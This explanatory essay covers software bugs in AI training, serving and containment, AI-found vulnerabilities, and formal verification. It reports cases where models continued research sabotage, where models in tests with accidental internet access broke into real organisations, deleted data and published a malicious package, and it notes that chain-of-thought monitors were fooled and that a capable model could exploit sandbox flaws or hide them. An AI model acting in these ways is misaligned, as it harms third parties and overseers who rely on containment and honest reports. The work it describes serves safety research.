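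The comparison does not establish whether the error or Mythos Preview's much greater general capability is responsible for this, and Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error. The cause is also unclear for a result in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a reader's notes on Anthropic's system card. Testers gave each model a piece of AI research in which small acts of sabotage had already begun. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its output was much more likely to be inconsistent with its chain of thought. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 all had the error, so its presence alone cannot explain why they differ.

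### How much the exposure matters

The sharpest criticism came from Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of AI systems that their developers cannot fully trust. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points to an earlier, separate error that had also exposed reasoning in the training of Opus 4.6. That error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, but these were concentrated near the end of training, where they could plausibly still influence behaviour. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after discovering the error so that it could not happen again.

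The post includes a third incident, in the training of an older model, Opus 4. It seems to have happened because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to keep rewards away from the chain of thought. This was not a programming error, because there was no settled intention for the code to depart from, and checking the code against its specification would not have found the problem.

Redwood Research thinks that errors like these could be fatal in more powerful systems. Developers plan to decide how far and how fast to advance AI by measuring their models' capabilities and alignment. If a measurement leaks into training, the model can learn to do well on it without becoming safer, and the developers then proceed with false confidence. Redwood also worries that companies are handing more development work to AI systems, which mostly try to do well in ways that somebody might check and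 so seem likely to miss such errors.

Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It does not believe they pose significant safety risks at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but it writes that they reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

For such a bug to be fatal, several more things would have to go wrong. The future model would need a harmful aim, the aim would have to be one that its reasoning would otherwise have revealed, and the developers' other checks would have to miss it as well. Anthropic itself regards reading the chain of thought as an unreliable way to detect harmful intentions in general, since models often leave things out. It claims only that a model gains little from long reasoning about a topic unless the topic appears legibly in the text. Redwood Research accepts that Anthropic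 did not treat this safeguard as a top priority, and does not take the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. The case is therefore good evidence that a bug can weaken a safeguard and leave the model competent, but little evidence about what happens after that.

A reader of the post objected that the error, though sloppy, may have had no effect, since a reward for completing an office task would not depend on Claude's reasoning even if the code could read it. The reply was that a grader's instructions naturally include parts of the developer's general rules for the model's behaviour, and those rules would count against a stated intention to misbehave. Even a grader that looks only for task completion might mark an attempt down if the model says it is going to cheat.

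The objection holds for reward code that ignores any extra text it receives, such as a script that checks whether a spreadsheet cell contains the right total. It fails for reward models, which are neural networks that process their whole input and may respond to any of it. Anthropic states that the reward code included preference models, a type of reward model, "in some cases", and that the exposure would have applied some supervision to the reasoning. If those cases were a small part of the 8%, the objection is mostly right about the size of the effect.

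One of the researchers behind the Redwood post guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents are not the main reason. Another possible explanation is that Claude sometimes reasons in the visible answer, where rewards legitimately apply, and habits learned there may spread to the chain of thought. The same post credits OpenAI with apparently not basing rewards on its models' reasoning.

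Correcting the code may not end the effect, whatever it was, because Anthropic begins training each new model partly on reasoning transcripts from earlier ones. Anthropic notes that this chain goes back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A model trained with correct code could therefore still inherit guarded reasoning. This is worse than the usual case, where fixing the code at least gives the next training run a clean start.

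Redwood Research estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error with a few hours of work, by reading a random sample of the reward code's inputs.

### Errors in serving software

Serving software can go wrong without any change to the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such errors, which overlapped in August and September 2025. A second Anthropic postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), describes one more.

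| Error | Period | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 18 September 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong characters appeared in answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No figure given |
| The likeliest next token dropped out | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | No figure given |
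| Earlier reasoning disappeared every turn | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No figure given |

The routing error sent ordinary requests to servers Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers accidentally made it much worse. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many misrouted, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. On Google's cloud service, the error rate stayed below 0.0004% of requests.

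The second error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The third error had a longer history. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software draws one at random from the most likely. Anthropic's code did the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler could run some steps in 32 bits. In the 16-bit format, 0.4010 and 0.4005 both round to about 0.4004, so two probabilities can be equal in one step and different in another. When steps disagreed like this, the software sometimes excluded the most likely token from the draw. Anthropic noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround.

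In August 2025 its engineers corrected the arithmetic and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the routine returned completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

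Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. Complaints began in early August but looked like the usual ones, and the company didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

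The 2026 error is simpler, and the intended behaviour can be stated in one sentence: if a Claude Code session has been idle for more than an hour, delete the old reasoning once. Instead, the code deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the fault hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took over a week. The other two problems in that postmortem, a lower default for how long Claude thinks and an instruction to write briefly, aren't bugs because both worked as designed, though they turned out to be bad decisions.

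The four bugs made Claude worse at its job, as most bugs would, but none gave it a new objective. They still reveal a problem for safety testing, which examines weights running on a particular set of programs. If the serving software later changes, people are using a combination of weights and software that nobody has tested. In 2025 it took weeks of complaints to establish that this had happened.

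### Errors in training code

The best-documented large training error outside a commercial laboratory occurred in 2022, when Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 graphics processors (GPUs) for three and a half months. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the error. A model of that size does not fit on one GPU, so the software splits its large layers into pieces and copies some small layers whole to several GPUs. These copies must stay identical. For the copied layers, a safeguard that limits the size of each weight update worked only on the first GPU, so the copies received different updates and drifted apart.

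Nothing crashed, and the training loss looked normal. The bug would have become obvious only when someone merged the pieces into a single model. The developers happened to find it after ten days, while investigating something else. Repairs took even longer, though Jiang and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how long. When they reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

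Errors of this sort are common when software first has to support a new model. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system that Amazon uses before its teams train newly released models. The system found 61 problems in September and October 2026, across five models and three training frameworks (shared code that many teams build on). Of these, 32 were silent, meaning training continued with no error message and a falling loss.

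In one case, the code that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of matrices in all 32 of the model's "experts", the sub-networks that divide up its work. The matrices are square, so their shape stayed the same and no size check failed. Training started at a loss of 17.08, instead of the 1.48 that correct loading gives. But the loss then fell, as it should, and the run passed the checks on whole training runs, which tested for stability and not for the loss value.

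Other silent problems would have been harder to spot even for someone who knew what number to expect:

- The code for GLM-5.3-Flash left the token that ends a reply out of training, so the model did not learn when to stop.
- One group of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received updates computed from eight times the correct gradient, because the software added up the same contributions twice across eight GPUs.
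- One memory-saving setting stored weights so coarsely that small updates rounded away to nothing. Of a sample of weights that a training step should have changed, 92% kept their old value.

At least 16 of the 32 silent problems occurred in runs that passed the whole-run checks. Wen and colleagues caught most of them by comparing each part of the training with an independent reference. *TTrace* (2025), which describes another tool for finding such errors, also warns that a faulty run can have nearly the same loss curve as a correct one.

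Of these bugs, only the missing end token trains the model into a specific bad habit, which is to keep generating text when it should stop. The others lose information or add noise, which makes the model worse but doesn't change its aims. This fits the earlier suspicion that few bugs resemble a reversed sign.

### How common are silent errors?

Software engineers have catalogued faults in machine-learning code for years. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) cites a 2018 study of programs written with the TensorFlow library and a 2020 taxonomy of real faults in deep-learning systems. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates crash bugs, which stop or hang a program or produce an obvious error, from silent bugs, which it sorts into nine kinds, including wrong outputs and wrong gradients.

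Estimates of the share of bugs that silently produce wrong results vary considerably. Chen and colleagues (2023), cited by Wen and colleagues, examined 1,000 bugs that developers had fixed in four frameworks and found that 24.3% had produced wrong results without a crash. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a compiler that speeds up models written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Of 138 high-priority reports about the compiler in the year to April 2025, 57 (41%) concerned wrong outputs with no crash or warning, almost as many as concerned crashes. The share was 26% in an older study of other machine-learning compilers and 52% in Amazon's search.

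These percentages measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted fixed bugs regardless of importance, Li and colleagues counted reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as urgent, and Amazon's checks target silent faults in code that few people have used yet. It seems safe to conclude that between a quarter and a half of the known bugs in this kind of software give no obvious sign. None of the studies gives the number of bugs per training run, the figure needed to fill in the first premise of the argument for catastrophe.

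Existing test tools cannot be relied on to find the remaining bugs. Li and colleagues ran five leading tools for testing machine-learning compilers against a set of known silent bugs, and together the tools detected 33.8% of them. The tools detected none of the bugs in which the compiler misread the structure of the user's program. The researchers' own tool, built around the patterns they had found, detected 23 new silent bugs, 14 of which PyTorch's developers marked as high priority.

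Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors with known causes and traced 32% to the user's own code, 32% to the framework, 12% to mathematical routines, 12% to hardware, 8% to compilers and 4% to other sources. Reading one's own code carefully would therefore miss most of the causes. The cases were found by searching for words such as "silent", so the sample can't be used to estimate how often errors are silent. It also includes mistakes that are not bugs in the narrow sense, such as a poorly chosen loss function.

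### Errors that training absorbs

None of these errors is reported to have caused a catastrophe. In the misconfigured cybersecurity tests of 2026, models broke into real organisations' systems, but the other errors mainly wasted computing, made answers worse and somewhat reduced confidence in a safety check. One reason the harm was limited is that training keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the loss, whatever the surrounding code computes, so a model can partly learn to compensate for a scrambled matrix or a weak update. Finished models can similarly recover from a garbled token.

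This tolerance makes each error less harmful but also harder to notice. Redwood Research points out that, in training, the general pressure to perform well can mask a problem and still leave behaviour worse in some respect that nobody measures. The tolerance therefore supports one premise of the argument about catastrophe, that errors go unnoticed, but weakens another, that they do much harm.

Test code can hide an error more completely. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents repair bugs planted in machine-learning projects, includes a bug that shifts the numbering of the answer categories by one. The model learns the task well and scores 0.953 on the validation data its developers watch, but it scores only 0.017 on the final test because the shift makes nearly all its answers wrong. This bug was deliberate, and anyone who looked at a few final answers would notice it, but it shows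 that a model with a good validation score can still fail almost completely.

All the AI models in the benchmark repaired silent bugs much less often than visible ones, which lends some support to Redwood Research's worry about leaving development to AI systems. But when Anthropic later gave its models the faulty change from March 2026 to review, along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug that its predecessor, Opus 4.6, missed.

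The record also contains only errors that somebody found and published. Of the 88 cases that Jiang and colleagues collected, 70 came from public bug reports on GitHub, 16 from discussion forums, and two from accounts by the organisations that trained the models. Companies' private training code has no public bug tracker, so outsiders learn of errors in it when the company discloses them. A developer that discloses such an error can expect both thanks and criticism. Redwood Research thanked Anthropic for being open about its errors, but accused the company of inadequate processes in the title of the same post.

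## Errors that an attacker or a capable AI can exploit

The errors in training and serving code caused harm whenever the faulty code ran, but an exploitable flaw, such as the one in the sandbox that checks a command before running it, causes harm only on inputs that almost never occur in ordinary use.

Suppose the software around an AI system has ten such flaws, each triggered by one possible input in 10¹². If the system receives a million random requests a day, the daily chance of triggering any flaw is about 10 × 10⁶ / 10¹², or 1 in 100,000, so its operators can expect one accident about every 270 years. But an adversary who has found one of the flaws can trigger it with every request.

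The low odds still protect the system from an adversary who only guesses, since guessing would take about 10¹¹ attempts on average. But someone who reads the code can work out the right input directly. The difficulty then depends mostly on how hard the code is to understand, rather than how rare the input is. Until recently this work needed scarce experts, who could spend months on a single flaw.

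### A flaw that fuzzers missed for 16 years

AI models can now do much of the code reading needed to find exploitable errors. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service relies on.

In the common H.264 video format, each frame consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table can hold numbers up to 65,535, and the programmers used 65,535 to mean "no slice here". FFmpeg's count of slices can go higher than that, but real videos have only a few slices per frame, so the count never gets near 65,535. If someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last slice has the same number as the marker. FFmpeg then treats a nonexistent block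 as part of that slice, writes outside the proper area of memory, and crashes.

Like the overflow in binary search, this flaw comes from a number that grew larger than its programmers expected. The marker dates from 2003, and a refactor in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. Every human reviewer since then missed it, as did fuzzing, which tests a program with many automatically generated inputs. Carlini and colleagues do not rate the flaw as critical, because an attacker could write only a few bytes and would struggle to do more than crash the program.

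The researchers found it with a simple search. They gave the model a program's source code and a running copy, in a container without internet access, and asked it to find a security vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over the network. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the cost of all thousand runs is the fairer figure.

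### From finding flaws to using them

An exploit is a program that uses a vulnerability to do something its author should not be able to do. Earlier models found vulnerabilities much more easily than they wrote exploits. To measure improvement at writing exploits, Carlini and colleagues used vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched them. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control of the processor 29 more times.

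The target was a test program that imitated part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox or its other layers of defence. The result is therefore a good comparison of two models, but it doesn't measure how often Mythos Preview could take over a real user's computer. Carlini and colleagues separately report complete attacks that got through browser sandboxes, but withhold the details because the flaws were still unpatched.

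Another test used about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that continually fuzzes important software. Each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. The researchers graded the worst crash from each run, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused one crash at tier 3 and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs, or about one run in 700. At that rate a single run would probably fail, but an attacker who can pay for thousands could expect several to succeed.

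Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive results, and the outside evidence is mixed. According to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, was comparable to Mythos. The company Aisle also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models. Reproducing a known result is easier than discovering it, but both findings suggest that Anthropic cannot keep this ability from attackers by restricting one model.

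R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking* describes other outside results. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reported that Mythos Preview found one confirmed, low-severity vulnerability in 178,000 lines of code. Earlier AI tools had found more, and he called the model's launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". In the AI Security Institute's tests, however, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the Institute's 32-step simulated takeover of a company network in six of ten attempts, up from three for the version tested in April. GPT-5.5 completed it in two. The internet company Cloudflare found that simply pointing a model at a large body of code gives poor coverage. It got useful results by running about fifty narrow searches in parallel and having a different model try to disprove each finding.

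Mozilla's experience was the opposite of curl's. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The two results are compatible because Firefox is a far larger program than curl, and curl's maintainers had already fixed what other AI tools could find.

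### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities that its models had found in open-source software as of 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those as real, though the confirmed ones include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The reviews prioritize the most severe findings, so the rate may differ for the rest. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, includes a copy of the totals from about five months earlier, which allows a comparison.

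| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. The comparison is rough because Anthropic later stopped counting many duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Also, 3,225 of the reports in the November total went to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms.

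The security company VulnCheck examined the published findings and noticed that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck treats this as a reason to report faster. The earlier patches also suggest that other people, possibly including attackers, can find the same flaws independently.

### Software that contains an AI

Developers rely on ordinary software to keep a model inside its sandbox. One common layer is a virtual machine monitor, which lets several systems share a computer while keeping them apart. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a flaw in a monitor written in a language that normally prevents a program from writing outside its own memory. The flaw was in a section of code without that protection, and it would let a system inside the virtual machine write to the monitor's memory. Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into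 a working exploit. Anthropic's dashboard also lists a high-severity flaw in Firecracker, which runs virtual machines, and a medium-severity one in runc, which runs containers.

A sandbox with ten flaws, each with a one-in-10¹² chance of being triggered by accident, is good enough to contain a program that only crashes or misbehaves at random. It is much less safe for containing a model that can read the sandbox's source code and experiment for hours. Even a model that isn't hostile might exploit a flaw if its only goal is to complete a task and it can't do so within the permitted limits.

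Carlini and colleagues expect defences to weaken if they only make an attack tedious, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to remain useful. Mozilla's engineers had built such a barrier into Firefox some years before they used AI to search it, by changing the design to rule out a whole type of sandbox escape instead of repairing each case separately. When they read the logs of the AI searches, they saw many attempts to use that route, which the design had stopped.

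### Evaluations that reached real organisations

Even a perfect barrier gives no protection if it isn't switched on. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. As is normal for such tests, they also ran without the safeguards against misuse that Anthropic puts on its released models. Between them, the models copied and deleted data and published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

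The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. This is better support for the premise that errors go unnoticed than the overnight error in GPT-2's training. The harm was also real this time, though far from catastrophic.

Several things went wrong at once, and a proof would have helped with only some of them.

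| Cause | Part in the incidents | What a proof could do |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | Anthropic does not name one as the cause | Rule out errors that violate the specification |
| Wrong configuration | The tests had internet access by mistake | Help only if the proof covers the settings as well as the code |
| Wrong assumption about the environment | Instructions said there was no internet access; some models treated real systems as simulated | Nothing, if the proof makes the same assumption |
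| The model's own conduct | Models ignored contrary evidence and took harmful actions to finish the task | Nothing directly, though a proved barrier could limit the harm |

A firewall can be proven to block every connection its rules forbid. If an operator loads rules that permit internet access, the firewall will allow it, even though the proof is still correct. A stronger proof could cover the rules too and show that no connection leads from the test to the outside world, but someone would still have to make sure that the test ran behind that firewall. A much simpler precaution is to try to reach an outside address before each test and cancel the test if the attempt succeeds.

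A wrong assumption can be hard to separate from bad conduct. Anthropic first said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. When its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its mistaken belief therefore looks partly like an excuse. Opus 4.7 seems to have made a careless assumption. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, and its attacks became much rarer when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

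In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates apply to real systems, because the models correctly said they were in a simulation.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. This is the best argument for strong containment, which would have worked however recklessly the models behaved. Monitors that read a model's chain of thought were less dependable. When Anthropic ran them on the Mythos 5 transcript, they missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that it was in a simulation. Such a monitor is itself a trained model, so proving the surrounding code correct would not have revealed this weakness.

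### Proving software or patching it

The strongest version of the case for proof is that a sufficiently capable adversary will defeat anything less. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that if no proof of a system's safety exists, malicious AI systems with at least human-level generality will very likely find and exploit its vulnerabilities. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. A proof also takes little computation to check, so people can accept one from an AI they do not trust. Galois, a company that sells formal verification, makes a similar case in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*.

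Tegmark and Omohundro suggest computer security as an early goal, since it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But this specification leaves a lot out. For example, an attacker who logs in with a stolen password doesn't violate it.

A capable adversary can also attack a proof's assumptions. In online comments, Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that nearby cells change their contents. A proof about software would normally assume that memory keeps what is stored there. Omohundro proposes modelling the physics of the memory chips as well, then generating programs that provably never cause the effect. This extends the guarantee to the hardware, but each added layer has assumptions of its own. He accepts that powerful AI systems will look for flaws in people's models,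 and wants systems that detect such attempts and that people can update.

Mozilla's developers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same advances in AI. Attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one flaw, while defenders had to find them all, and each one took a lot of effort to find. If finding flaws takes little effort, defenders can look everywhere. "The defects are finite," Mozilla writes, adding that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it has seen from Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues also expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzing did, after a difficult transition.

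How much it helps to repeat a search for flaws depends on why the search misses them. Suppose misses are random, and a defender and an attacker each have a 90% chance of finding any one of ten flaws. If each searches once, the attacker has a 61% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. If the defender searches three times, that chance falls below 1%. But if a flaw is too difficult for the defender's model to find, repeating the search does not help, and an attacker with a better model may still find it. Firefox's history gives some reason for concern. Mozilla's first collaboration with Anthropic, using Opus 4.6, led to fixes for 22 security bugs, and the early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 more. Programmers also keep adding code, and Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand.

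Defenders also have to install the patches. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that defenders will probably win eventually on phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to update. Cars, fridges and electrical transformers may remain exposed for years, and the essay recommends putting devices that nobody can patch behind restrictive firewalls. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) still describes companies that take weeks or months to install a patch.

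An AI developer is in a better position than the owner of an old transformer. It controls its own machines, can patch them quickly, and can use its best model to search its sandbox for flaws before anyone else does. The search is less reassuring if the suspect model does it, since it could leave a flaw out of its report. Patching after a successful attack may also be too late if a dangerous model has escaped. So Omohundro's claim that only proof is enough is too strong for a browser, but more plausible for the small core of software that confines a very capable model. Engineers have already proved the correctness of operating-system kernels of about that size, though an adversary could still attack whatever those proofs assume.

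## What a correctness proof guarantees, and how proved software has failed

The guarantee from a correctness proof is conditional: it holds only if the trusted base behaves as people assume. Let T stand for "the trusted base behaves as assumed", P(x) for "input x satisfies the precondition", and S(x, f(x)) for "what the program does on x meets the specification". The theorem then has the form

T ⇒ for every x, if P(x) then S(x, f(x)).

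In the binary search example, P was that the list is in order, and T wrongly included integers with no upper limit.

A program with such a theorem can still fail for four reasons:

- Wrong specification: the program meets S, but S is not what people need.
- False assumption: the machine or its surroundings differ from the model in the proof.
- Unproved code: the error is in software outside f, such as a library or the code that reads files.
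- Faulty tool: the software that should check the proof accepts something that isn't a proof.

These categories overlap because every proof assumes that the surrounding unproved code works. Here, an error belongs to the unproved code category if correcting that code would remove the error.

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, stress that a proof is about a model of a system, while security is a property of the real one. No observation can refute a sound proof, so the theorem remains true even if someone breaks into the proved system with the Rowhammer attack on its memory chips.

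### How much testing would it take?

Unlike a proof, testing runs the real program on a real machine, so it doesn't depend on a model of either, but it covers only the inputs somebody tried. That is good enough for most software, but it becomes a problem when failures have to be extremely rare.

Some safety-critical systems were required to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. This requirement prompted Littlewood and Strigini's well-known 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). In the 1993 paper, they observed that software in the most critical roles usually comes without a rigorous demonstration that it is dependable enough.

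Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate λ. The chance that it runs for h hours without failing is e^(−λh). If λ is 10⁻⁹ per hour and the test lasts 10⁹ hours, this chance is about 37%, so a system that only just misses the requirement would still pass more than a third of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a test of about 3 × 10⁹ hours. Even 10⁹ hours is 114,000 years on one machine, or 11 years on 10,000 machines.

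In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion for a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. They also ask whether developers could save time by extrapolating from earlier repairs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

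Testing takes much less time for a program that receives few inputs and runs quickly. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing takes about 16 months. A script that grades a model's finished answers might be fast enough to test this way. But the calculation is valid only if the test inputs resemble those in actual use, and an adversary will choose inputs unlike the ones tested.

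A proof covers an adversary's inputs too, but it doesn't establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour either. If a proof depends on 20 independent assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 82%. A false assumption doesn't always cause a failure, but these numbers can't justify a claim of one failure in 10⁹ hours.

### What the theorems about seL4 and CompCert cover

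seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what memory each program may use and how programs communicate. Its proof, written in Isabelle, compares the kernel's C code with an abstract specification that leaves many details open. For example, such a specification might require the kernel to give a program some free block of memory without fixing which one. Code that always picks the first free block satisfies this, and code that picks a block already in use does not.

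The theorem is that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows. The specification doesn't allow a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a memory area, so the C code cannot have one if the proof's assumptions hold. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, one of the kernel's verifiers, who explained in 2009 that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation". People looking for attacks can then concentrate on the assumptions.

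CompCert is a C compiler for several kinds of processor. A proof in Rocq shows that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. Compiler correctness matters for any proof about source code, including seL4's, because a faulty compiler can turn correct C into incorrect machine code.

| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| What the theorem covers | The C code does only what the abstract specification allows | The compiled code behaves as the C source does |
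| Assumptions about the machine | The hardware matches the model, so memory changes only when a program writes to it | The models of C and of the processor's instructions are right |
| Unproved code (early versions) | The C compiler, start-up code and some hand-written machine code | Part of the code that reads C programs, and the assembler that produces the final machine code |
| Outside the theorem | How long operations take | Programs whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined |

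CompCert's theorem does not cover programs with undefined behaviour, which is a large exception. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and a compiler may do anything with a program that triggers one. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a case from Google's Native Client, a sandbox for programs from the web. A routine refactor made a safety check shift a 32-bit number by 32 places, which is undefined, and the compiler replaced the check with an instruction that does nothing.

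Joining proofs can remove some assumptions. Chlipala's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* gives the example of a processor and its software. If engineers prove each correct separately, they must trust their description of the processor's instructions. If they instead prove one theorem about the whole machine, covering only the bytes that go in and come out, any important mistake in that description will block the proof, so they no longer have to trust the description.

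Finding out what a theorem covers can be hard. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. They also found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" and "bug free", though the project carefully explains on its own website that the proofs don't guarantee this.

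### Evidence that proved code works

The best evidence comes from trying to break proved and unproved programs in the same way. Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program prints a single number that depends on the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the majority's, that compiler was probably wrong.

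In three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The researchers needed only a few hours to find both kinds of error in each commercial compiler.

CompCert also had errors, but in unusual places. Six bugs that silently produced wrong code were in the unproved part that reads C programs. One made CompCert get the wrong answer when it compared −1 with a number that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs arose because the model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert produced −44,432 where the smallest permitted value was −32,768. The assembler rejected these instructions, so neither bug silently produced wrong code. The testers also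 found a few crashes.

CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover more of the compiler. Yang and colleagues then tested the new version for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong-code errors. Csmith found errors in the optimisation stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. Part of the difference may be that CompCert attempts fewer optimisations, which leaves fewer places to make a mistake.

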